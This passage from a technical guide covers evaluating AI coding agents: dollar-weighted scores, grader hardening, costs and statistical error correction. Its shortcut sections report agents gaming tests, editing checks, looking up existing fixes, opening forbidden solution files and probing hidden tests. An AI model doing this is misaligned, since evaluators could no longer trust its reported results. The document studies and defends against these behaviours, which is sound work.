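A freelancer won't normally accept a job for less than the work is worth to them, and a client won't offer more than they expect to gain. The price therefore shows that the client expected the fix to be worth at least that much, but it may be worth far more. A $50 repair to a payment form could save a shop thousands.

Prices can also change while the task stays the same. Suppose a client offers $250 for a bug fix, gets no takers, and raises the offer to $500 and then to $1,000. The extra $750 may reflect difficulty that the client had underestimated, but it may also reflect a confusing description, a tight deadline or a shortage of available freelancers that week. A benchmark that weights tasks by final price would count this bug four times as heavily as one that a freelancer accepted at $250.

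When a task's price reflects difficulty, it reflects difficulty for people rather than for AI. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that pay in the Remote Labor Index correlates well with the hours freelancers reported. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on the index don't fall as hours increase. Current models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Price may be a better guide to difficulty for AI in SWE-Lancer, because the Center accepts that coding tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI.

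Some of the prices are also uncertain. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index reported their own prices, and Mazeika and colleagues didn't adjust them for inflation. Experts wrote GDPval's tasks for the benchmark, so its dollar values are estimates rather than payments.

Still, equal weights are not neutral. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the economic output of AI systems with their energy use, notes that GDPval's public set has five tasks for each occupation, whatever the occupation's size. An average with equal weights therefore reflects how the makers chose the tasks. The paper instead weights occupations by their sector's share of GDP and by employment. In a repository benchmark, equal weights similarly favour whatever kind of task was easiest to collect. They are still better for measuring how often an agent succeeds, while prices are better for measuring how much of a past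 budget its successes cover.

### Why a dollar total isn't a forecast of earnings

A model that earned $112,000 on SWE-Lancer did not earn any money, and it wouldn't necessarily earn that much by taking on similar jobs. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office and professional work, describes weighted scores as performance scores and "not measures of economic return". Several parts of a freelancer's work are missing from the benchmarks:

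- There is no client. The agent gets a finished description and never has to find out what somebody wants. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client.
- There is no competition. A freelancer has to win the job first. If many agents could do it, the price would probably fall, but the benchmark keeps the price from a time when people did the work.
- There is no revision. Brand and Burnham note that agents in the benchmarks they reviewed get one static prompt and submit one set of results. This can also count against agents, since a client might have paid after a small correction.
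- Failure costs nothing. A wrong patch earns $0, although in practice it could cost the client hours of checking or damage customers' data.

For example, an agent that solves 80 of 100 tasks at $250 each earns $20,000 on the benchmark. If the client spends $50 reviewing each of the 100 patches, and each of the 20 wrong patches causes another $500 of damage, the costs total $15,000 and the net benefit is only $5,000.

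Mazeika and colleagues include some of the costs in a measure they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which the total cost of all projects falls if the buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each one:

autoflation = 1 − sum(cheapest acceptable cost) / sum(human cost)

If a person charges $200 for one project and $800 for another, and an agent can complete only the first for $20, the total cost of the two projects falls from $1,000 to $820. Autoflation is then 18%, whereas the agent's share of the money earned would be 20%.

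The formula leaves out what the buyer spends on failed attempts and on finding out that they failed. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every run had used its full budget, an accepted project would have cost about $950 ($150 / 0.158), compared with a mean human price of $633. Most runs probably cost less, since the Center chose the limit so that few would reach it. A buyer would need to know the actual spending to tell whether the agent saved money.

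### What to publish beside a dollar total

*SWE-Manager* (2026), which presents a model for choosing between proposals, sets a good example. It reports the number and percentage of tasks solved alongside the dollars earned and the percentage of available money earned, separately for coding and managerial tasks. Inspect Evals also reports accuracy and counts with the money.

An evaluator should add the effective number of tasks and the result without the most expensive task. For the benchmark with 99 tasks at $250 and one at $32,000, a report might look like this:

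| What to publish | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Dollars earned, out of $56,750 | $51,750 (91%) | $20,000 (35%) |
| Effective number of tasks | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Dollars earned without the most expensive task, out of $24,750 | $19,750 (80%) | $20,000 (81%) |

Agent A's large lead in dollars comes from one pass or fail verdict on the one large task, since the agents did almost equally well on the 99 small ones. Someone should read both agents' patches for the large task before the results are published. Mazeika and colleagues similarly audit every project that their evaluators marked as successful.

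The evaluator should also state where the prices came from, which version of the dataset the agents attempted, and how many attempts they had. Inspect Evals has removed three faulty coding tasks from SWE-Lancer, which lowers the maximum possible earnings by the amount those tasks paid. By default, it counts a task as solved if any of the agent's attempts passes, so running the benchmark five times instead of once can raise the total even if the agent hasn't improved. The evaluator should report the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, alongside the earnings.

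## Shortcut solutions and how to harden a grader against them

A score in dollars gives an agent credit for every pass, however the agent obtained it, and so do most other scores. Some passes come from shortcut solutions. These are patches that satisfy the grader without doing what the task asked, or correct patches that the agent obtained by means the task forbids. They differ in what the grader fails to observe:

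| Shortcut | What the grader fails to observe | Graders at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The patch handles only the tested cases | How the code behaves on other inputs | Every grader that runs tests |
| The agent alters the tests, their settings or the environment they run in | Whether the intended checks ran | Graders that run code, and static analysers that use the project's settings |
| Comments, names or the agent's own report make the patch look better than it is | Whether those claims are true | Judges, voters and, to some extent, maintainers |
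| The agent looks up the existing fix | Where the patch came from | Every grader that receives only the patch |

In the expense tracker, a patch that rejected a missing amount only when the description was "Taxi" would pass the browser test, but every other expense without an amount would still appear in the list.

Presentation can sway a judge even when nobody intends it to. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that longer variable names and comments vouching for the code tended to make judges more favourable in all five programming languages tested. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) examines similar shifts by changing cues in the judge's prompt while keeping the code the same.

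### Fitting the visible tests

Scores on FeatureBench and NL2Repo-Bench rose sharply when agents could see the tests, but neither study showed how much of the gain would benefit a user. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving agents one set of tests and grading their work with a second, hidden set. Its 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature alone, and the hidden tests combine features in ways the specification already requires.

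Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but with the agent program Claude Code, the pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. One agent's "compiler" was 2,900 lines of code that matched memorised test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, their term for exploiting a grader, but ordinary bugs also widen it. Weaker models had larger gaps, which could reflect a lack of skill as easily as a tendency to cheat.

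### How instructions and access change the rate

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity by making tests contradict the request. A simple example is a test that asserts 7 is not prime. They told agents to follow the request and to stop if they found a faulty test, so any pass meant the agent had disobeyed.

The researchers changed the tests of 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks in two ways. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two checks contradicted each other. On the contradictory version, they also varied the agent's working conditions:

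- With looser instructions, GPT-5's rate rose from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.
- When agents could stop and ask for a person's help, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 changed much less.
- Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

Instructions mattered more on short programming-contest problems, where the strictest wording cut the rate at which GPT-5 exploited the tests from 92% to 1%. These rates come from tasks with no honest way to pass. An agent that can solve a task has less reason to exploit its tests, so the rates on ordinary tasks are probably lower.

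Those models are from 2025, but newer ones still exploit tests. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran ImpossibleBench on four 2026 models, which exploited the tests in 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark of test exploitation, the same models did so in at most 2% of tasks.

Their own experiment measured something else. They placed a folder with the solution and the tests in each of 89 command-line tasks and recorded whether the agent opened those files:

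| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting any information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't open solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
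| Don't read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

The first row is less clear evidence of disobedience than the later rows, because the notice in the folder described the files but didn't forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The later rows show that a general warning helps less than naming the forbidden files, which an evaluator can do only after discovering the leak.

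### Looked-up answers

Suppose one agent works out a fix and another copies the same fix from the project's website. The two patches are identical, so a grader that receives only the patch can't tell them apart, even with more tests or a better judge.

A patch can resemble the original fix without being copied, because many fixes are only a few lines long and two programmers could easily write the same one. An agent could also reword a fix it had copied. Finding out where a patch came from therefore requires a record of what the agent read and did.

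Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, audited such records in June 2026. Jain describes the audit in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An auditing agent examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro tasks without knowing which had passed. It concluded that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts. Opus had found the merged change or corrected file on the public web in 57% of attempts, and in the repository's history in 9%.

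Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history removed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Opus 4.8's score fell by only 14.1 points, even though successful lookups account for about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%). The model apparently solved most of those tasks when it couldn't look up the answer, although it may have remembered some fixes from training.

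The overly strict tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro may explain part of the drop. An agent that solves the problem independently may fail these tests because it misses unstated details that it would have gotten right by copying the original fix.

Researchers at Scale AI later examined newer models. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, distinguish two kinds of undeserved pass. An unearned pass doesn't reflect the ability the task was meant to measure. It is also a violation if the record shows a shortcut, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. These are their results for selected SWE-bench Pro tasks:

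| Model | Passed tasks with a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 (0%) |

GPT-5.1 Codex received unearned passes on another 29 tasks, but there was not enough evidence that it had deliberately exploited anything. Counting only violations would therefore miss most of its unearned passes.

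The newest models' low rates don't prove that they are more honest. Luo and colleagues didn't give every model the same access to the internet and the repository history, so Fable 5.1 and Astra may have had fewer chances to look up answers.

### One model, three time horizons

After an evaluator finds violations, the score depends on how it counts them. METR (2026) faced this choice in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

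| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

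Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would always have failed without the shortcut, and counting it as success assumes that the model would always have succeeded. Excluding those runs is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

Cursor's results suggest that, when a rerun is possible, closing the known routes to the answer and running the model again is better than rescoring the original run. Opus 4.8 originally scored 87%, and would have scored about 32% if every pass in which it looked up the answer counted as a failure. With the known routes closed, it scored 73%, which neither count would have predicted.

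### Grade in a fresh environment

The first hardening step is to grade the patch outside the agent's workspace. The grader should apply the patch to a clean copy of the project, restore the original tests and their settings, and then run the checks. This protects both static analysers and every grader that runs code.

The agent's workspace also needs to be cleared of existing solutions before work starts. Cursor replaced each repository's history with a single starting version and blocked the network except for approved package sources. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on a method for training agents, reports that agents also recovered code from leftover builds and duplicate source folders, including in FeatureBench. *Maco-RL* removed these copies and restored protected test files before scoring. Removing solutions helps every grader, including judges and voters, because none of them can tell from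 a patch's content that it was copied.

Checking a repair requires both replaying the recorded shortcut and having agents attempt the task again. In one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to the fix in the repository's history, and the recorded shortcut no longer worked. But a copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. The evidence for this procedure comes from only three tasks.

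A sealed environment can't remove what a model memorized in training. It also blocks access to documentation that a developer would normally use, so a lower score may partly reflect the loss of legitimate help.

### Keep the checks hidden

Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench reduced the rate of exploitation to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and prevented agents from editing the tests, though agents could still write code specifically for the test cases they saw.

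This step mainly helps graders that use tests, and it is fair only if the request is complete. Feedback can also reveal hidden tests. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about METR's hidden tests.

Showing agents their score can also tempt them to take shortcuts. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) found that agents exploited a public score in 403 of 1,326 runs on machine-learning tasks. Those tasks aren't repository changes, but the result is a reason to hide the running score from agents.

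When grading with a rubric, the evaluator can hide the criteria from the agent and hide the agent's own report from the judge. Voters can also compare results without reading the agents' claims about them. Neither precaution removes persuasive comments inside the code, and there is little evidence of how much either helps in grading repository changes.

### Try deliberately bad solutions before release

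FrontierCode's rubric writers try to get bad patches past their own rubrics, and developers who strengthen tests check that the new tests reject wrong variants. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows why these checks are useful. In a sample of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 28.5% had tests that accepted a patch confirmed to be wrong.

Models also scored 14.1 percentage points higher on the weakly tested tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult. Some of the extra passes may come from wrong patches, but these tasks may also be easier in ways the ratings missed.

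*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes how to automate the search:

1. An attacking model reads the grader's code, which it can't change, and tries to pass without doing the task.
2. A judge decides whether a pass came from a shortcut or an honest solution.
3. Another model repairs the grader if the pass came from a shortcut.
4. The system accepts the repair only after validation, and the attacker tries again.

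A hardened grader should also be tested on honest solutions, since a grader that rejects everything would stop every attack. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) found that models could exploit 16% of 1,968 command-line tasks. Its repairs stopped every tested attack on one set of tasks. But on Terminal Bench, they reduced the success rate of documented attacks only from 50% to 39%, and that of attacks without hints from 39% to 17%. Honest agents did about as well after the repairs as before.

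Rubrics also need hardening against shortcuts. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested generated rubrics against answers written to exploit them, using 45 difficult questions. Even the best generator's rubrics rewarded such answers in 36% of cases. For one generator, the measured rate ranged from 33.3% to 75.6% depending on how the researchers verified exploitation, with the same rubrics, answers and scores. The questions weren't repository tasks, so the rate for rubrics that grade patches is unknown.

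### Inspect a sample of passing runs

Inspection is the only one of these steps that can reveal a lookup after it has happened, so it helps every grader, as long as the evaluator saves complete records. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs to look for, such as searches for an issue's exact title and edits to test settings or expected results.

An unusual score can show where to start looking for shortcuts. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how a model's SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no similar gain on other benchmarks. Poolside investigated and found a shortcut.

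The evaluator should also inspect a random sample of ordinary passing runs. If 5% of passing runs used a shortcut, an inspector who recognised every shortcut would need to check about 60 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An inspector who recognised only half of them would need to check about 120.

Models can do much of the review, but they also miss violations. In ImpossibleBench, two Claude models detected 86% to 89% of violations on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks. One model accepted an agent's claim to have kept an old behaviour for compatibility, although the request was to change it.

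Luo and colleagues use a second judge to challenge the first, and another model to settle disagreements. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs. They agreed on 31, and the models matched them on all of those. This result is encouraging, but it leaves out the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed, which are probably the hardest.

### State in advance how violations count

Before the first run, the evaluator should write down which sources the agent may use, what counts as a violation, and who decides unclear cases. The evaluator should also give the agent these rules so that it can follow them.

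The scoring rule should cover unearned passes as well as deliberate violations. One reasonable rule is to count both as failures in the main score, publish how many there were, then repair the environment and rerun the affected tasks. For a payout-weighted score, the evaluator should also publish the payouts attached to those passes. In an arena, the organiser can exclude votes on results that broke the rules. No study has compared such rules across all these kinds of grader.

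The right rule also depends on what the score is for. A company that lets its developers search the web could let agents do the same in its own trial and count a fix found online as a success. It should describe the result as success with web access, because the score won't show whether the agent could have fixed the bug on its own.

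## Choosing a grader by cost and error rate

A grader's total cost includes setup for each task, the cost of each verdict, and upkeep. Setup covers what a task needs before anyone can grade a patch for it, such as a working environment, tests or a rubric. Upkeep means keeping old tasks usable and rechecking the grader as agents change.

total cost = tasks × setup + patches × cost per verdict + upkeep

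Setup is the cost that varies most. Generating 500 rubrics costs $125 at the median price of $0.25 each. At 40 expert hours each, the 150 FrontierCode tasks come to 6,000 hours, which would cost $600,000 at $100 an hour. These prices aren't for equivalent work, since nobody has checked the generated criteria, while maintainers wrote FrontierCode's criteria and tried to cheat them.

For graders that run code, the environment can be the largest setup cost. In *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models tried to build environments for 40 repositories in nine languages, and the best model succeeded 37.7% of the time. For *SWE-Compass* (2025), a coding benchmark, automated builds initially worked for about 2% of pull requests, and experts raised the share to about 8%. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), the paper's tool built environments for 180 of 200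 repositories, and Claude Code did so for 171. These success rates are far higher, but they count environments that build, whereas the two older studies also ran tests. The tool's environments averaged 3.3 GB, so storing all 180 takes about 600 GB.

The cost per verdict matters more as more patches share the same setup. Gerek and colleagues paid a median of 8.4 cents per task to judge all of its patches, typically 15. That was about a third of what the task's rubric cost.

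If a provider retires the judge, the evaluator can run a new one on the patches that people have already labelled, but a new agent usually requires new labels.

### What grader errors do to a pass rate

Let p be the share of an agent's patches that are correct, FR the grader's false-reject rate and FA its false-accept rate:

observed pass rate = p(1 − FR) + (1 − p)FA

If p is 50%, FR is 5% and FA is 15%, the observed rate is 47.5% + 7.5% = 55%. Solving for p gives the correction that Li tried with judges:

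p = (observed pass rate − FA) / (1 − FR − FA) = (0.55 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 0.50

The correction comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave a way to adjust it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this adjustment to language-model judges.

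Grader errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. The observed rate is too high when the true rate p is below FA/(FA + FR) and too low when p is above it. In this example the threshold is 75%, and an agent with a true rate of 90% would score 87%.

Published error figures often need converting before use. Suppose 80 of 100 patches pass and 16 of those 80 are wrong. The published figure might be 20%, the share of passing patches that are wrong. But if the 20 failing patches are also wrong, the grader accepted 16 of 36 wrong patches, so FA is 44%.

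FA and FR are themselves estimates from a labelled sample. Lee and colleagues account for this in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)²FA(1 − FA)/m₀ + p²FR(1 − FR)/m₁] / (1 − FR − FA)²

Here o is the observed pass rate, n is the number of graded patches, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct patches that people labelled. With 500 graded patches and 50 labels of each kind, the 95% margin in the example is about ±9 percentage points. Having people label 100 random patches without the grader would give ±10, so the grader adds very little. With the error rates that Li measured for GPT-6 Sol (22% and 40%), the margin would be ±26, much wider than with human labels alone.

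Lee and colleagues derive when the corrected grader is worth using. If the two error rates are equal and p is 50%, both must be below about 15% for the grader to beat human grading with the same number of labels, even if it grades unlimited patches. They checked seven judges against this condition on Chatbot Arena votes, and none met it.

### When error rates differ between agents

Suppose agents A and B are both right half the time, and people measured the grader's error rates on A's patches, finding that it rejects 5% of correct patches and accepts 15% of wrong ones. B's wrong patches are more convincing, so the grader accepts 30% of them. B's observed rate is then 62.5%, against 55% for A. Correcting both with A's error rates gives (0.625 − 0.15)/0.80, or 59%, for B and 50% for A. The correction widens B's false lead from 7.5 points to 9 because it divides the gap by 0.80. A less accurate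 grader would widen it further.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting those verdicts with shared error rates put it 33 points lower, with a confidence interval entirely below zero.

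Fiedler recommends reporting 1 − FR − FA separately for each system. A large difference between systems is a clear sign that they shouldn't share error rates, but sharing can still mislead when the difference is small. On maths questions, the confidence interval for the difference included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead. Li's attempt to reuse error rates on patches also failed.

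A safer method is to label a random sample of each agent's own patches and use the grader to refine the result:

estimate = share correct in the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on all patches − its pass rate on the sample)

PPI++ estimates the share of correct patches by adjusting the rate people find in a sample, using the grader's verdicts on all the patches. The weight on this adjustment, λ, shrinks towards zero as the grader gets worse. Suppose people find 52 of 100 sampled patches correct, and the grader accepts 58 of those 100 and 55% of all 500. With λ = 0.8, the estimate is 0.52 + 0.8 × (0.55 − 0.58), or about 50%, with a margin of about ±7 points. Fiedler found PPI++ the most dependable of the methods tested, though it put Gemma's biology lead at about 15 points, which was too high.

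### The graders compared

An empty cell means that there is no good evidence. Setup costs are per task unless the cell gives another unit.

| Grader | What it observes | Setup cost | Cost per patch | Known error evidence | Main shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-derived tests | Cases from one pull request | An environment | A test run | About 20% of leading agents' passes were wrong (SWE-ABS) | Handling only the tested cases |
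| Strengthened tests | More cases for the same request | An environment, $1.60 to $2.50 in model fees, and review | A test run | Too strict on 53 of 500 tasks before manual correction (SWE-ABS) | Handling only the tested cases |
| Browser scripts | The running application | An environment and scripts | 3 to 4 minutes of machine time for SWE-Lancer's user tool | 3 of 198 tasks excluded as faulty (Inspect Evals) | Changing only what the page shows |
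| Browser agent | The running application | An environment and written instructions | $1.48 per workflow with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.4% agreement with people on single steps, for Sonnet 4.5 | Changing only what the page shows |
| Project's own suite | Behaviour that the suite covers | Under an hour of manual work for 24 projects (FeatureBench) | A test run | | Copying the published code |
| Generated rubric | The diff | $0.25 | Half a cent | 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one (Gerek and colleagues) | Persuasive names and comments |
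| Rubric revised by developers | The diff | Model fees and two developers' time | | Rejected 3 of 44 valid patches and accepted 22 of 71 invalid ones (Shi and colleagues) | Persuasive names and comments |
| Maintainer review | Correctness, quality and fit | | A maintainer's time | Accepted about 68% of original fixes (METR) | Persuasive names and comments |
| FrontierCode's combined checks | Behaviour, scope and quality | Over 40 expert hours | | 81% fewer errors than other benchmarks, by Cognition's own account | Looking up the fix |
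| Static analysis | Patterns in the source | A set of rules | | About half of the code that Semgrep flagged was harmless (SecureVibeBench) | Suppressing warnings |
| Pairwise preference | Which result people prefer | A way to show both results | A voter's time | 86% of votes went to the top completion (Copilot Arena) | Attractive appearance |
| Payout-weighted score | The price of solved tasks | Payment records and another grader | The other grader's cost | The other grader's errors | The other grader's shortcuts |

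### Combining graders in sequence

A team can run the cheapest checks first and run the more expensive ones only on changes that pass. Syntax and build checks come first, then tests, then a judge, then people.

Suppose half of 1,000 patches are correct, and the tests reject 5% of the correct patches and pass 15% of the wrong ones. Then 475 correct patches and 75 wrong ones pass. A judge can read these 550 for less than $3. If it flags 10% of the correct patches and 60% of the wrong ones, it flags about 48 correct and 45 wrong. Rejecting every flagged patch would leave 30 wrong patches but discard 48 correct ones. If people instead review the 93 flagged patches at 15 minutes each, they can keep the correct ones, and the review takes about 23 hours. Reviewing all 1,000 patches would take 250 hours.

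The judge's error rates must be measured on patches that have already passed the tests, since both may miss the same subtle mistake. In the study by Shi and colleagues, about a third of the patches that passed both a test and the judge were still wrong.

People should also check some patches that every grader accepted. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had an inexpensive judge check maths answers. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of those from a model 28 times its size. In a separate experiment, they repeatedly retrained a model on corrections to the answers the judge had rejected. The error rate calculated from the judge's verdicts stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

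A stronger judge accepted only 5% to 9% of wrong answers on harder problems. But one such judge rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which would send many good answers to the next, more expensive stage.

### How many patches people should check

Labeling about 100 patches per agent is a reasonable start. If each agent's rate has a margin of ±7 points, the difference between two agents has a margin of about ±10, so 100 labels per agent are too few to confirm a five-point lead.

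Checking more of the patches on which graders disagree makes better use of people's time. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, did this with 120 runs graded by both a model judge and programmed checks. One person labelled the runs without seeing either verdict, and a second person also labelled them all. The two agreed on 93.2% of the 111 runs that neither had marked unsure.

A sample like this needs reweighting. Suppose the tests and the judge both accept 250 of 500 patches, both reject 170, and disagree on 80. People check 30, 30 and 60 patches from these groups and find 27, 3 and 36 correct. In the sample, 55% of patches are correct, but weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of (250 × 0.9 + 170 × 0.1 + 80 × 0.6)/500, or 58%, for all 500.

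### A web application without tests

A team has 40 past requests and wants to compare two agents, which means grading 80 patches. If writing and checking browser scripts takes two hours per request, the scripts cost $8,000 at $100 an hour. Written instructions for a browser agent might take half an hour per request, or $2,000. With three workflows per request at $1.48 each, running the browser agent on all 80 patches costs about $355 per comparison. The scripts would recover their extra $6,000 after about 17 comparisons, ignoring machine time and repairs.

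For a single comparison, the team should check the browser agent's verdicts against a person's on a few dozen workflows, then use the agent for the rest. The team should write scripts only for workflows it will test with every release, such as payment. Either way, the tests should check the saved data as well as the page.

### A library with a strong suite

Here the project's own tests are the best choice because they already exist and cost little to run. The team can have agents rebuild removed features, with the tests for those features hidden. For bug reports, the suite shows only whether a patch broke something, so each bug also needs its own test.

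Generating extra tests for 100 tasks would cost about $250 in model fees, at $2.50 per task. Someone who knows the library should check the tests for needless requirements. People should then look first at patches that failed only one or two tests, where a false reject is most likely, and at a random sample of the passes. The team needs a judge only if it also cares about code quality.

### Private repositories that are hard to build

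The company should first give a coding agent a fixed time limit, perhaps a day, to build each repository. Recent results suggest that many will build, and running even a few tests provides evidence you can't get from the diff alone. Changes to repositories that don't build need a syntax check, static analysis and a rubric.

For 100 tasks and three agents, generated rubrics cost about $25 and 300 verdicts about $1.50. Developers' time is far more expensive. Two developers each spending ten minutes on every rubric would need 33 hours in total to revise them. Labelling 40 patches per agent at 15 minutes each would take another 30 hours, bringing the total to 63. Reading all 300 patches would take 75 hours, so using the judge saves only 12 hours.

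Each further agent then takes 10 hours of labelling instead of 25, but the estimate is less precise. With error rates like those in the study by Shi and colleagues, labelling 40 patches gives a margin of error of about ±13 points, compared with ±10 for labelling all 100.

A company choosing once between a few agents should therefore have developers read the patches, with the agents' names hidden and a shared rubric for each task. If it expects to test new agents every few months, it should invest in revised rubrics and a judge, keep the rubrics fixed, and label a fresh sample for each agent. Gerek and colleagues also suggest grouping failed criteria by module and task type, which might show, for example, that a cheaper model is good enough for small fixes in one part of the code. They haven't tested this use, so the company should have developers read some of the cheaper model's patches before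 relying on it.
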